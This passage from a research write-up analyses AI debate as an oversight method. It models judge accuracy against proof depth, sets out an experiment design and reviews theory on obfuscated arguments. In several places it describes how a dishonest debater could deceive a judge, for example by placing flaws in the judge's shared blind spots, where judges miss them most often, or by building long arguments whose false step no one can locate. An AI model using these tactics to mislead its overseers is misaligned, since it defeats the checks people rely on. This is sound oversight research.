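This gives 99.5% accuracy at one hop and 94.5% at ten, beating direct judging at every depth, but it requires a judge that can detect when its own derivation has failed. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that their strongest judge was less accurate after a debate than alone, so it evidently combined the debate with its own reasoning less effectively.

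### Ceiling and floor effects

Debate's advantage over direct judging grows to about 15 percentage points at 20 hops and peaks at about 20 points near 45 hops. It then shrinks to 14 points at 100 hops and 5 at 200. Every parameter stays the same at all depths, so the peak does not come from a change in the debaters or the judge.

Debate has little room to improve accuracy on shallow problems when the direct judge already gets most of them right. With current judges on PrOntoQA, the direct judge is wrong only 2.5% of the time at one hop, so even a perfect protocol could raise accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

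Debate's advantage shrinks toward zero on very deep problems because all three protocols approach a floor of 50% accuracy. At 200 hops, direct judging has fallen to 50.0% and debate to 55.4%. The gap is largest at intermediate depths, where the direct judge is already failing but debate still works.

Debate's advantage can also be measured as a ratio, by dividing its margin over 50% by direct judging's margin over 50%. This ratio is 0.8 at one hop, 1.2 at ten and 4.2 at forty, and it keeps rising at all greater depths. Beyond 45 hops, debate's advantage therefore grows as a ratio even though it shrinks in percentage points.

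Ceiling and floor effects can also hide a bad protocol. If debate is less accurate than direct judging at every depth, the gap will still shrink as both approach 50%, and an experimenter who looked only at deep problems might conclude that debate was just as accurate.

### The judge's own derivations

A constant *q* fits the ProLong results when the amount of text stays the same. In the shared-program test from *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, four models averaged 85.5% at depth 0 and 68.3% at depth 10. The curve starts at 85.5% instead of 100% because models make errors even when they only have to look up a fact in a long program. A curve whose margin over 50% shrinks by 6.4% with each extra hop matches the accuracy at both ends and stays within four points of it at every depth between them. This gives a *q* of about 0.94, close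 to the 0.95 in the table.

The formula fits poorly for the original programs, which get longer as they get deeper. A constant *q* that matches the models' 69.8% at depth 10 would predict 84% at depth 4, where they scored 98%. Real problems usually get longer with depth too. Direct judging may therefore stay accurate to greater depths than the formula suggests and then decline faster, in which case debate's advantage would appear later and more suddenly.

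Variation between problems can also reduce debate's advantage. If per-step accuracy is 1 on half of the problems and 0.9 on the rest, as in the mixture used for ProofWriter, direct judging scores 75.4% at 40 hops instead of 56.4%. If the debate formula stays the same, debate leads only from 7 to 45 hops, after which direct judging is ahead again.

### What separates debate from consultancy

Debate's advantage over consultancy is smaller, at 0.6 points for one hop and 9 for forty, with a peak of about 10 points near 68 hops. The reason for this gap becomes clearer if the judge settles disputes in a debate exactly as it checks steps in a consultancy. Suppose each side disputes one step. The judge catches the bad step with probability *h*, wrongly objects to the sound one with probability *f*, and guesses if it finds both steps good or both bad. Working through the four cases gives

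*c* = ½ + (*h* − *f*)/2

With the chosen values this is 0.89, almost the 0.9 in the table. Debate accuracy is then

½ + *r*(*d*) · (*h* − *f*)/2

The consultancy formula is identical except that it has (1 − *f*)^(*d* − 1) in place of *r*(*d*), because the judge has to search for the flaw without a debater's help. For a judge who does better than chance on single steps, debate has the advantage if the honest debater is more likely to find the flaw than the judge is to get through the sound steps without wrongly objecting to one.

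Current models may make far fewer false objections than the 2% per step in the table. In the proof-checking test by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of correct proofs with a median length of about 72 steps, which corresponds to an *f* of about 0.2%. With this value and everything else unchanged, assigned consultancy's lead over debate would keep growing from less than half a point at one hop to ten points at 40 hops, where consultancy would score 86.9%. A difference of about two percentage points in how often the judge objects to a sound step can therefore determine whether debate gains or loses ground against consultancy as depth increases.

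But better models may also make better debaters. Gemini 3.1 Pro located 88% of the planted errors in the same test, and GPT-5.2 accepted 88% of the correct proofs. If Gemini were the honest debater and GPT-5.2 the judge, the two protocols would score about the same on proofs of this size. The original choice of 0.8 for *h* is better supported, because it is within the range of current models. The published rates imply an *h* of about 0.90 for GPT-5.2 and 0.36 for DeepSeek Reasoner.

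These estimates come from planted errors, though. A dishonest consultant would make subtler errors, which would lower *h* and also be harder for a debater to spot.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's results on shorter proofs also suggest that false objections don't compound at a constant rate. If a judge wrongly rejected the same share of proofs at every length, consultancy accuracy would hardly fall with depth. Debate's advantage would then shrink wherever the honest debater became less likely to find the flaw in a longer proof.

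### Varying the debater and the judge

The next table shows debate accuracy, in percent, under other assumptions. Each row changes one thing from the original calculation.

| Assumption | 1 hop | 5 hops | 10 hops | 20 hops | 40 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate values | 89.6 | 88.0 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 76.8 |
| Debater finds 99% of flaws at every depth | 89.6 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
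| Debater no better than the judge, *r* = *q*^*d* | 88.0 | 81.0 | 73.9 | 64.3 | 55.1 |
| Judge barely able to settle a step, *c* = 0.55 | 55.0 | 54.8 | 54.5 | 54.1 | 53.3 |
| Debater and judge both blind to a fifth of flaws | 81.7 | 80.4 | 78.9 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
| Direct judging, for comparison | 97.5 | 88.7 | 79.9 | 67.9 | 56.4 |

Irving and colleagues assume something close to a debater who finds nearly every flaw at any depth. With such a debater, debate accuracy stays flat as depth increases, and debate's advantage over direct judging grows toward 40 points without ever shrinking. The flat checking curves of strong models support this assumption only weakly, because so few of the proofs were faulty.

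Repeatedly halving the dispute would put the debater between this case and the original one. Bob needs about six correct replies to Alice's midpoint claims to find the flaw in a 40-hop argument. If each reply is correct with probability 0.99, he finds the flaw with probability 0.94, which would give debate an accuracy of 87.7%. But the first midpoint is a 20-hop problem, and Bob is unlikely to get it right as often as a two-hop problem unless he already has his own proof.

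Debate doesn't help when the debater is no better than the judge. In the third row, the debater has to derive the answer to find the flaw, and fails as often as the judge would. Debate trails direct judging at every depth, by 9.5 points at one hop and 1.3 points at forty. The gap narrows only because of a floor effect.

In the debate experiments, too, debate did worse when the judge was the same model as the debaters. Elasky and colleagues also report that their critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions rather than by inventing objections to right ones. In the formulas, this means a low *r* was the critics' main limit.

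Still, *r* = *q*^*d* is probably too pessimistic when the proof is written out. The proof-checking results suggest that a debater may find flaws in long derivations it could not have produced itself. If no debater can locate the flaw, however, *r* is zero regardless of the judge's ability.

### When the judge cannot settle the disputed step

Finding the flaw helps little if the judge can't tell which debater is right about it. With *c* at 0.55, debate overtakes direct judging only at about 56 hops, and its lead never exceeds 1.5 points. With *c* at 0.5, the judge scores 50% at every depth, even if the honest debater never misses a flaw.

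Some evidence suggests that *c* can be high. Models often reject their own invalid steps when shown those steps in isolation, and debate tries to create the same situation for the judge. In the three logic and code pairings where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so these judges lost little of what the critic had found. However, Gemini Pro 1.5's own faulty logic accounted for 11 of the 12 misjudged PrOntoQA debates that Kenton and colleagues analyzed.

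A judge's unaided accuracy may not predict how well it judges debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between two claims about a little-known scientific or technological development, then to choose again after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.068). Human judges, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic, improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. A separate group who questioned a single consultant didn't improve.

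These questions are about facts, not deductions, so they have no proof depth. But two judges with similar unaided accuracy had opposite results, which shows that *c* has to be measured in debates.

In the formula, *c* can also fall below ½ if the judge has a consistent weakness that liars can exploit. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. Suppose *c* is 0.4. The judge's accuracy is then 40% if the honest debater finds every flaw and 50% if the honest debater finds none. A more capable honest debater lowers the judge's accuracy because each dispute gives the liar a chance to exploit the weakness.

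The calculation assumes *c* is the same at all depths. That is reasonable if the judge can check the disputed step against the text of the problem, as with "every tumpus is a yumpus". But some disputes are about whether an earlier conclusion was established, and the judge then has to trace the argument back. There *c* would fall with depth, and debate would lose part of its advantage on the problems where direct judging is weakest.

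### When debater and judge miss the same flaws

The debate formula treats the debater's success and the judge's success as independent, but models from the same family may share blind spots.

In the table's blind-spot row, one flaw in five looks sound to both the honest debater and the judge. Debate then keeps four fifths of its margin over 50%, and it overtakes direct judging at about 11 hops instead of between five and six. Consultancy also loses a fifth of its margin, because the judge misses those flaws there too. With the original parameters, debate therefore stays ahead of consultancy, but by less.

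The assumption of one flaw in five applies only to honest mistakes. A dishonest debater who knew about the blind spot would put every flaw there, and accuracy under both protocols would fall to chance. This would probably be easier in longer proofs, which have more places to hide a flaw. The probability of finding the flaw could then fall with depth even if the honest debater checked each step as well as before.

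Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges when one isn't reliable enough. This helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven model judges and found no significant improvement in accuracy, even with more judges. When similar judges discussed a debate, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. In panels of different kinds of judges, minorities with the wrong answer corrected it more often than minorities with the right answer gave it up.

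## How to measure each protocol at each depth

An experiment could show whether debate improves relative to the other protocols as proofs get deeper by running every protocol on the same generated questions at several depths, such as 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 hops, with at least two judges of different strength. The questions are easy to generate. Keeping everything else constant is harder, because deeper problems usually have longer texts and longer proofs too.

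### Building the questions

Each problem needs a true chain and a decoy chain of the same length. A three-hop version could look like this:

> Every lempus is a tumpus. Every tumpus is a rompus. Every rompus is spotted. Every wumpus is a yumpus. Every yumpus is a vumpus. No vumpus is spotted. Nell is a lempus. True or false: Nell is spotted.

The program writes two three-step proofs, a correct one for "true" and an invalid one for "false". To write the invalid proof, it follows the correct proof up to a random point, makes one invalid step onto the decoy chain, and continues with rules from the problem. If the second step is the invalid one, the proof goes from lempus to tumpus, then to vumpus by the invalid rule that every tumpus is a vumpus, and ends with the conclusion that Nell is not spotted. In half of the problems, the program swaps "every" and "no" in the two rules about spots, so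 that "true" and "false" are correct equally often.

The false proof must look like the true one. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) had a model write wrong answers to school mathematics problems. They told it to include the faulty step, because a judge might notice a missing step without understanding the mathematics.

The experimenter can use the same text for all five depths, as in ProLong's shared-program test. If both chains are 20 hops long and the kinds at five levels have their own properties, the experimenter can ask about a property two hops from Nell or one 20 hops away, using the same 49 sentences each time. A separate experiment can hold depth at 10 and add 50 or 200 irrelevant sentences to measure the effect of distractors.

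Only branching problems can separate depth from proof length. If the last rule has four conditions, each at the end of a four-hop chain, the proof has a depth of 5 and a length of 17. Comparing it with a single 17-hop chain would show whether judges have more trouble with the longest path or with the total number of steps.

### Choosing depths and judges

A pilot should first measure, at each depth, how accurately judges and debaters solve the problems alone and how often debaters find a planted error. The five depths above are only a starting point, because some current models solve 20-step problems without a mistake, and debate could not improve such a judge's accuracy. The experimenter would then need a weaker judge, a limit on the judge's reasoning, or longer chains. A reasonable rule is to keep the depths at which the judge alone scores between about 60% and 90% and the debaters still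 find most planted errors.

The pilot needs its own questions. If its scores were reused as the direct-judging results, the experimenter might pick a depth because the judge scored low there by chance, which would make debate look better than it is.

Using two judges also helps explain any effect of depth. Suppose the weaker judge scores 75% alone at 5 hops and the stronger one scores 75% alone at 15. If debate helps both equally, depth may matter only because it makes the problem harder for the judge. If debate helps less at 15 hops, the longer proof itself probably causes difficulty for the debaters or the judge.

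Each judge needs its own baseline because, in the code experiments by Elasky and colleagues, changing the judge or prompt altered debate's advantage mainly by changing the score after consultancy.

### What the judge reads

The table lists six conditions. The generator supplies the proofs, and the advocates add speeches about them.

| Condition | The judge reads the problem and... | Verdicts per question |
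|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | nothing else | 1 |
| One proof, no advocate | one proof, true in one run and false in the other | 2 |
| Assigned consultancy | the same proof and a consultant's speeches | 2 |
| Open consultancy | the proof of the consultant's chosen answer, and its speeches | 1 |
| Both proofs, no advocates | both proofs | 1 |
| Debate | both proofs and both debaters' speeches | 1 |

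The two conditions without advocates show what the speeches contribute. They matter especially here because a judge with both proofs can find the disputed line by comparing them, as in the 2024 PrOntoQA debates. Debate could therefore beat consultancy, and by more on deeper problems, even if the debaters said nothing useful. To show that the arguments helped, debate would have to beat the condition in which the judge sees both proofs without speeches.

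Jiang and colleagues use a related control called double consultancy, in which the judge sees independent answers from two consultants. Recchia and colleagues note that an earlier study found it was the strongest baseline tested. Adding this control would separate the effect of hearing two sides from the effect of letting them respond to each other.

Supplying the proofs also makes word limits less of a problem. Kenton and colleagues allowed three 150-word turns. Debaters who had to write out a 20-hop proof themselves would have one turn left for argument, and at 30 hops they would have none. If the proofs are supplied, a fixed limit applies only to the commentary. An experimenter who wants debaters to write their own proofs could raise the limit by fifteen words per hop, but the transcripts would then get longer with depth.

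The judge should have the same reasoning allowance in every condition. Otherwise debate could appear to help only because the judge reads steps it could have written itself. The experimenter should also record how much reasoning the judge writes, since it may use less of its allowance after reading a long transcript.

Consultants and debaters should get the same instructions about honesty and persuasion. For open consultancy, the results at each depth should also include how often the consultant chooses the right answer, so that readers can separate the consultant's errors from the judge's.

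### How many questions

At 80% accuracy, the standard error with *n* questions is √(0.8 · 0.2/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. With 128 questions, the number Kenton and colleagues used per task, the interval is about ±7 percentage points. Dividing those questions among five depths leaves about 25 per depth and widens the interval to about ±16 points.

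Even ±16 is too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated this kind of interval and found that, with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails for a judge who gets 25 out of 25 right, because it gives an interval of ±0. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 87% to 100% for the same score.

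Detecting a change in debate's advantage between two depths requires many more questions, because the estimate combines four uncertain accuracies. Suppose debate and assigned consultancy both score 80% at the shallow depth, but debate scores 75% and consultancy 65% at the deep one. Debate's advantage has grown by 10 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula that can be adapted to this case:

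*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · *V* / *δ*²

*n* is the number of questions per cell (one protocol at one depth), and *δ* is the change to detect, 0.10. *V* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four accuracies, which is 0.735. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With these values, each cell needs about 580 questions. With 25 per cell, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 48 percentage points or more.

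Those figures assume different questions in every cell. Giving both protocols the same questions reduces the number needed, because some questions are hard under either protocol and this shared difficulty cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one score from the other. About 290 questions per depth are enough if the correlation between the two verdicts on a question is 0.5, and about 400 if it is 0.3.

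Using 400 texts with one question per depth would produce 32,000 verdicts across the six conditions and two judges. For a fixed number of verdicts, new questions are more useful than repeated answers. In an example by Miller, a second answer to every question reduces the variance by a third, whereas doubling the number of questions would reduce it by half with the same number of answers.

Adding questions does not show whether a result holds for other judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, recommends adding judges before adding items. Two judges are enough to detect a difference between them, but too few to support a claim about weak judges in general.

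Questions from the same text are not independent, because a confusing text may make all five of its questions harder. Miller found that accounting for this made standard errors about three times larger on one reading test with several questions per passage. The problem is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The usual remedy is to resample whole texts instead of single questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for data that are paired and grouped in this way.

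### Testing whether the gap changes

A mixed logistic model can analyze all depths together. For debate and assigned consultancy, it could take this form:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ · *D* + β₂ · *d* + β₃ · *D* · *d* + *u* + *v*

The left side is the log-odds of a correct verdict. *D* is 1 for debate and 0 for consultancy, *d* is the depth in hops, and *u* and *v* are random adjustments for the difficulty of the question and of the text. The protocol-by-depth interaction, β₃, is the change in debate's log-odds advantage over consultancy with each extra hop. Fitting the model to each judge separately avoids treating two judges as a random sample of all judges.

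The adjustments *u* and *v* matter. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, the corresponding regression adjusted only for which model answered. Its 2,400 answers came from just 50 programs, so the reported uncertainty is probably too small, especially for the effect of context length, because context length varied only between programs.

An interaction in log-odds can have the opposite sign from one in percentage points, as in this invented example:

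| Depth | Consultancy | Debate | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 5 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 60% | 70% | 10 | 1.6 |

The gap in percentage points doubles from 2 hops to 20, but β₃ is negative because debate multiplies the odds of a right verdict by a smaller factor at 20 hops. Both descriptions are correct. Percentage points show how many more right verdicts debate produces, which is probably what most users care about. The experimenter should choose the main measure before seeing the data, since otherwise they could pick whichever one supports the conclusion they prefer.

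The standard logistic model also suits these problems poorly in two ways. It allows accuracy to fall to zero, but guessing scores 50%, so a version with a floor at 50% is more suitable. It also assumes that each hop changes the log-odds by the same amount, but debate's advantage may well rise and then fall, and a straight line fitted to that curve could have a slope near zero. Treating the five depths as separate categories would show the curve's shape but requires more data.

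### What to report besides accuracy

Accuracy can stay constant while the judge's behavior changes. Suppose a judge in assigned consultancy accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones at 5 hops, and 70% and 20% at 20 hops. Accuracy is 75% at both depths, but false rejections rise from 10% to 30% and false acceptances fall from 40% to 20%. Reporting both rates would show whether judges of finished proofs become more skeptical with depth, as ProLong's solvers did.

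The judge should also name the first invalid step whenever it rejects a proof. Raw scores for locating that step are not comparable across depths, because a judge that picks a step at random is right half of the time at 2 hops and 5% of the time at 20. The experimenter should therefore report each score next to the chance level for that depth.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong target for oversight research, partly because a judge can score well just by deferring to a truthful model. They propose the agent score difference, which measures how much more an agent gains by arguing for the truth:

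log *t* − log *w*

A protocol can be measured at each depth by the difference ln *t* − ln *w*, where *t* is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after an agent argues for it, and *w* is the same probability for the wrong answer. If *t* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. It is zero for a judge who believes every argument, because *t* and *w* are then equal.

The experiment used a version based on squared errors, with a formula that simplifies to 2(*t* − *w*). With equal numbers of right and wrong arguments, the average probability the judge assigns to the right answer is ½ + (*t* − *w*)/2, so this version carries the same information as that average. Accuracy in open consultancy is different because it also depends on how often the consultant is right.

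They tested GPT-4o mini as the judge on 100 school mathematics questions. The table converts their scores with this formula.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Average probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

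Consultancy did far worse than a single argument without questions. The researchers conclude that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants also had a different prompt, which told them it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. The experiment can't separate the effect of the questioning from the effect of the prompt, which is a good reason to give all advocates the same instructions.

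The researchers also suggest looking at a protocol's worst results instead of its average, since one missed failure could be catastrophic. With planted errors, the experimenter can easily calculate the false acceptance rate separately for errors near the beginning, middle and end of the proof. A skilled liar would put the error where judges miss it most often, so the highest of these rates is a better guide to deliberate deception than the average.

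### How the experiment could mislead

Most design faults bias debate's measured advantage in a predictable direction.

| Fault | Likely effect on debate's measured advantage |
|---|---|
| The text gets longer with depth | Too large over direct judging on deep problems |
| The direct judge has less room to reason | Too large over direct judging |
| Wrong proofs contain many obvious errors | Too large over direct judging, too small over consultancy |
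| Consultants have a more aggressive prompt than debaters | Too large over consultancy |
| Speeches with a fixed word limit must contain the whole proof | Too small on deep problems |
| The analysis omits questions that a judge failed to finish | Too small over direct judging on deep problems |
| The judge is near 100% on shallow problems | Too small there, so it appears to grow with depth |
| Judge and debaters share blind spots | Too small compared with a more varied set of models |

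When a direct judge runs out of tokens on a question, the experimenter should count the question as wrong or as a guess, and report how many such questions there were. The judge is most likely to run out of tokens on deep problems it can't solve, so omitting those problems removes its failures. This is an exception to the normally good practice of comparing protocols only on questions that every condition completed. Elasky and colleagues lost fewer than 5% of their questions by following that practice.

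A harder problem is that models may be poor liars. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments assume current models can imitate dishonest behavior reasonably well. If they can't, debate would look too good compared with direct judging, while its lead over consultancy could be overstated or understated. A second version of the experiment could give the dishonest advocate the error's location or let it write the false proof itself. A program could still use the generator's rules to find the first invalid step.

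## What depth curves imply for overseeing long derivations

Depth curves from generated tasks apply only partly to mathematical proofs, arguments about code and research reasoning. Such arguments often leave out steps and depend on premises that a critic could dispute. They can also go wrong without any single step being clearly false.

Christofides' algorithm finds a round trip through a list of cities that costs at most 3/2 as much as the cheapest possible trip. The proof fits in two lines. The cheapest network connecting all the cities costs no more than the best trip, and the extra links that the method adds cost at most half as much as that trip, so the total is at most 1 + ½ = 3/2 of the optimum. The proof also assumes that a direct route never costs more than a detour, which is easy to leave out. Airfares often violate this assumption, but a judge who checked only the two stated lines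 would find nothing wrong.

*Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (Yang, Tazwar and colleagues, 2026) uses this proof as the simplest example of its task, which asks models for 34 research-level proofs about route-planning algorithms. The best model succeeded on 9 when given only the problem and the algorithm. Supplying the lemmas, intermediate results that the published proofs rely on, helped more than supplying the final ratio. The models were writing proofs rather than judging them, but a judge who doesn't know the lemmas would lack the same knowledge.

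An error can also be spread across many steps. Suppose an estimate passes through ten steps, each of which replaces a quantity with one that is up to 5% larger. Each replacement is a fair approximation, but the final figure may be 63% too large, since 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63. A judge who has to name the first invalid step can't answer well, because no single step accounts for the error.

### The reliability that long proofs require

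Even with explicit steps and agreed premises, length makes heavy demands on a judge. Suppose the judge should accept a correct 1,000-step proof 90% of the time. If false objections compound at a constant rate *u* per step, then

(1 − *u*)^1000 = 0.9

and *u* is about 0.0105%, or roughly 1 in 10,000. A proof ten times as long requires a rate ten times lower.

At the per-step rates implied by Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proof-checking test, GPT-5.2 would accept only 17% of correct 1,000-step proofs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would accept about three quarters.

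A rate this low is also hard to confirm. Finding no false objections in *N* sound steps shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*N*. Confirming a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 sound steps with no false objections. That is about 420 proofs of 72 steps, the median length in that test, which had only 247 correct proofs.

Debate reduces this demand because the judge only has to check the step that an opponent disputes, though the opponent has to find the flaw. A false-objection rate of 1% would then be good enough.

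### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can find the faulty step. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The simplest illustration uses prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. She argues in 91 steps that 2 does not divide 8,633, 3 does not divide it, and so on up to 92. She can stop there because two factors above 92 would have a product greater than 8,633.

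Bob can show that she is wrong without looking at any of these steps. For any odd prime *p*, dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^8632 by 8,633 leaves 7,020, so 8,633 is not prime. But Bob can't tell from this calculation which step is false. The false step is the one about 89, since 8,633 = 89 · 97.

With 91 steps, Bob can try them all. Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A computer can quickly show it is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Halving the dispute, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, doesn't help either. Alice can claim the number has no factor below some value *X* and none above it, and Bob knows one of these claims is false but not which.

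Spot checks are little use to the judge. If one of the 91 steps is false, a judge who checks 10 at random will find it 11% of the time. A judge who finds no error in those 10 should raise the probability that Alice is right only from 50% to 53%. Reaching 90% would take 81 checks without finding an error.

Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's argument. He relies on a proof that the remainder test is valid, and she can insist that this proof contains an error she can't locate. The judge then has two long arguments and the same accusation against each.

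Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate in practice, because an honest debater could explain why a search through possible factors is suspicious. Their physics examples are more troubling. They believe they could construct a false argument that looked like an honest one for every physics question they had studied, including one about a ball on a string. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, assumes the subclaim, and repeats the process. The debater doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 1 in 1,024.

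Honest arguments about the same questions were also long and fragile. Two had about 30 statements each when less than half of the argument was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to side with the honest debater. People who knew the rules of debate well built these arguments, so the examples show that such arguments exist but not how often a language model would produce them.

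A planted error in PrOntoQA doesn't test for obfuscation. A debater can check each step with one lookup, so reading every line carefully will reveal the error, and doubling the number of lines only about doubles the work. In the prime-number example, checking a single subclaim such as "there is no factor below *X*" can be as hard as finding the factors. A generated test of obfuscation would need debaters who can work out the answer but not the truth of every step. A program could create such a test by multiplying two large primes and keeping them secret, which would also let the experimenter label every subclaim with certainty.

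### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy is to make debaters expand hard subclaims. In the main protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could check, Bob names one step, and the judge checks only that step. The debate is doubly efficient because the honest debater does a feasible amount of work and the judge does far less. Alice could not defend a false claim about RSA-2048 this way because she would have to write more steps than any computer could produce.

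If human judgments are consistent, the honest side can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is. This theorem assumes that an argument of feasible length exists, that careful people could check all of it, and that the debaters can predict how people would judge any step.

The first of these assumptions may often fail. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short in a form an AI can judge can be far too long to write in a form people can judge. The debaters then have to explore the long version piece by piece, and the obfuscation problem returns.

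The guarantee is weaker when people disagree about a step. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would see a clear methodological flaw in it. Bob objects, and human raters judge only that study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

The number of judgments in this version grows with *K*², where *K* is the factor by which small changes in the judgments can be magnified in the probability of the final result. In a strict derivation with *n* steps, *K* is about *n*. With 100 steps, for example, if each judgment becomes 0.01% less likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right falls by about 1%. The theorem would then require a number of judgments proportional to *n*², which is more work than checking every step. The method saves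 work only when *K* is well below √*n*.

The published protocol samples the disputed judgment 192 · (150*K*)² · log 100 times, which is about 20 million even when *K* is 1. The constants in a proof are often far larger than they need to be, so a practical version could probably use many fewer samples.

These results are theorems, not experiments with language models. The closest experiment covered here is the set of code debates by Elasky and colleagues, in which a critic could point to a specific fault. One judge used the critic's objection to find a case the program handled wrongly. Another accepted a faulty program after incorrectly claiming that it handled the disputed case. The theorem for consistent judgments assumes that such mistakes do not occur.

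### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets the prover, Alice, leave subclaims unexpanded but no longer requires the estimator, Bob, to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. In the last round, a person judges one small claim. Alice gains points if she correctly predicted the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she was wrong.

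Suppose Alice divides the 91 steps of her argument that 8,633 is prime into seven groups of 13. Bob knows that one group contains a false step but doesn't know which one, so he gives each group a 6/7 chance of being entirely true. Alice picks a group and says that his estimate is too low. If a person could check the whole group, she would gain 1/7 if it was true and lose 6/7 if it was not. If she has to pick at random, she breaks even on average, because six of the seven groups would gain her 1/7 each and the other would lose her 6/7. Bob therefore also breaks even on average without finding the flaw, and Alice earns nothing for her original claim because Bob has correctly estimated that 8,633 is not prime.

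The main theorem has two parts. An honest Alice who can answer all her subclaims earns at least a known average reward, whatever Bob does, provided her argument is stable. If Alice is often wrong, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can keep her average reward below that level. Training both models to win should therefore lead Alice to answer nearly all questions correctly, although the reward in any single debate can still be misleading. The number of subclaims per round must be small, because each extra one multiplies the bound on Bob's computation by about eight.

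Stability limits how much small doubts about the subclaims can add up. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most *ρ* · *ε*, for some number *ρ*. Suppose two thirds of studies show that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Overturning that conclusion would take serious flaws in a quarter of the favorable studies, so *ρ* is 4, however many studies there are.

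A strict derivation fails if any subclaim is wrong. If a conclusion needs ten subclaims and each is wrong in a different 1% of cases, the conclusion fails in 10% of cases, so *ρ* is 10. With *d* rounds of splitting, training needs on the order of *ρ*^*d* debates to produce a useful signal. Three rounds of splitting into ten subclaims cover 1,000 steps. A strict derivation of that size needs about 1,000 debates, which is no better than picking steps at random. An argument of the same size with a *ρ* of 4 needs about 64.

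Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that may depend too precisely on each subclaim. If Alice knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, she loses. Similarly, ProLong's models wrongly answered "unprovable" on many deep problems. The paper is theoretical and recommends features for future experiments to test. Its July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

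### Arguments that survive a few errors

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that debate will have two equally capable models, one of them truthful. They prove that a single model can convince a judge without an opponent if the result is robust, meaning it stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgments are wrong. The judge can then rely on spot checks. If changing the result takes errors in more than 1% of the judgments, 300 random checks of a wrong result will find an error 95% of the time, whether there are 10,000 judgments or a million. If the result depends on every judgment, the judge has to check them all.

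Barnes and Christiano reached a similar conclusion about debate. They suggest trusting an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it has many flaws.

| Method | Human judgments as the argument grows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Check every step | Proportional to the number of steps | A very low rate of false objections |
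| Random spot checks | Fixed for a given robustness | A few wrong judgments can't change the result |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Fixed, or proportional to *K*² if people disagree | Debaters can write out the whole argument |
| Prover-estimator debate | One per debate, but training needs about *ρ*^*d* debates | The prover can answer every subclaim, and the argument is stable |

A strict derivation is fragile by all these measures because one bad step invalidates it. Doubly-efficient debate still works well if each step is unambiguous, as in PrOntoQA. But if a long argument is both strict and open to disagreement at every step, none of these methods can guarantee a correct judgment with little checking.

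### Model judges of mathematical proofs

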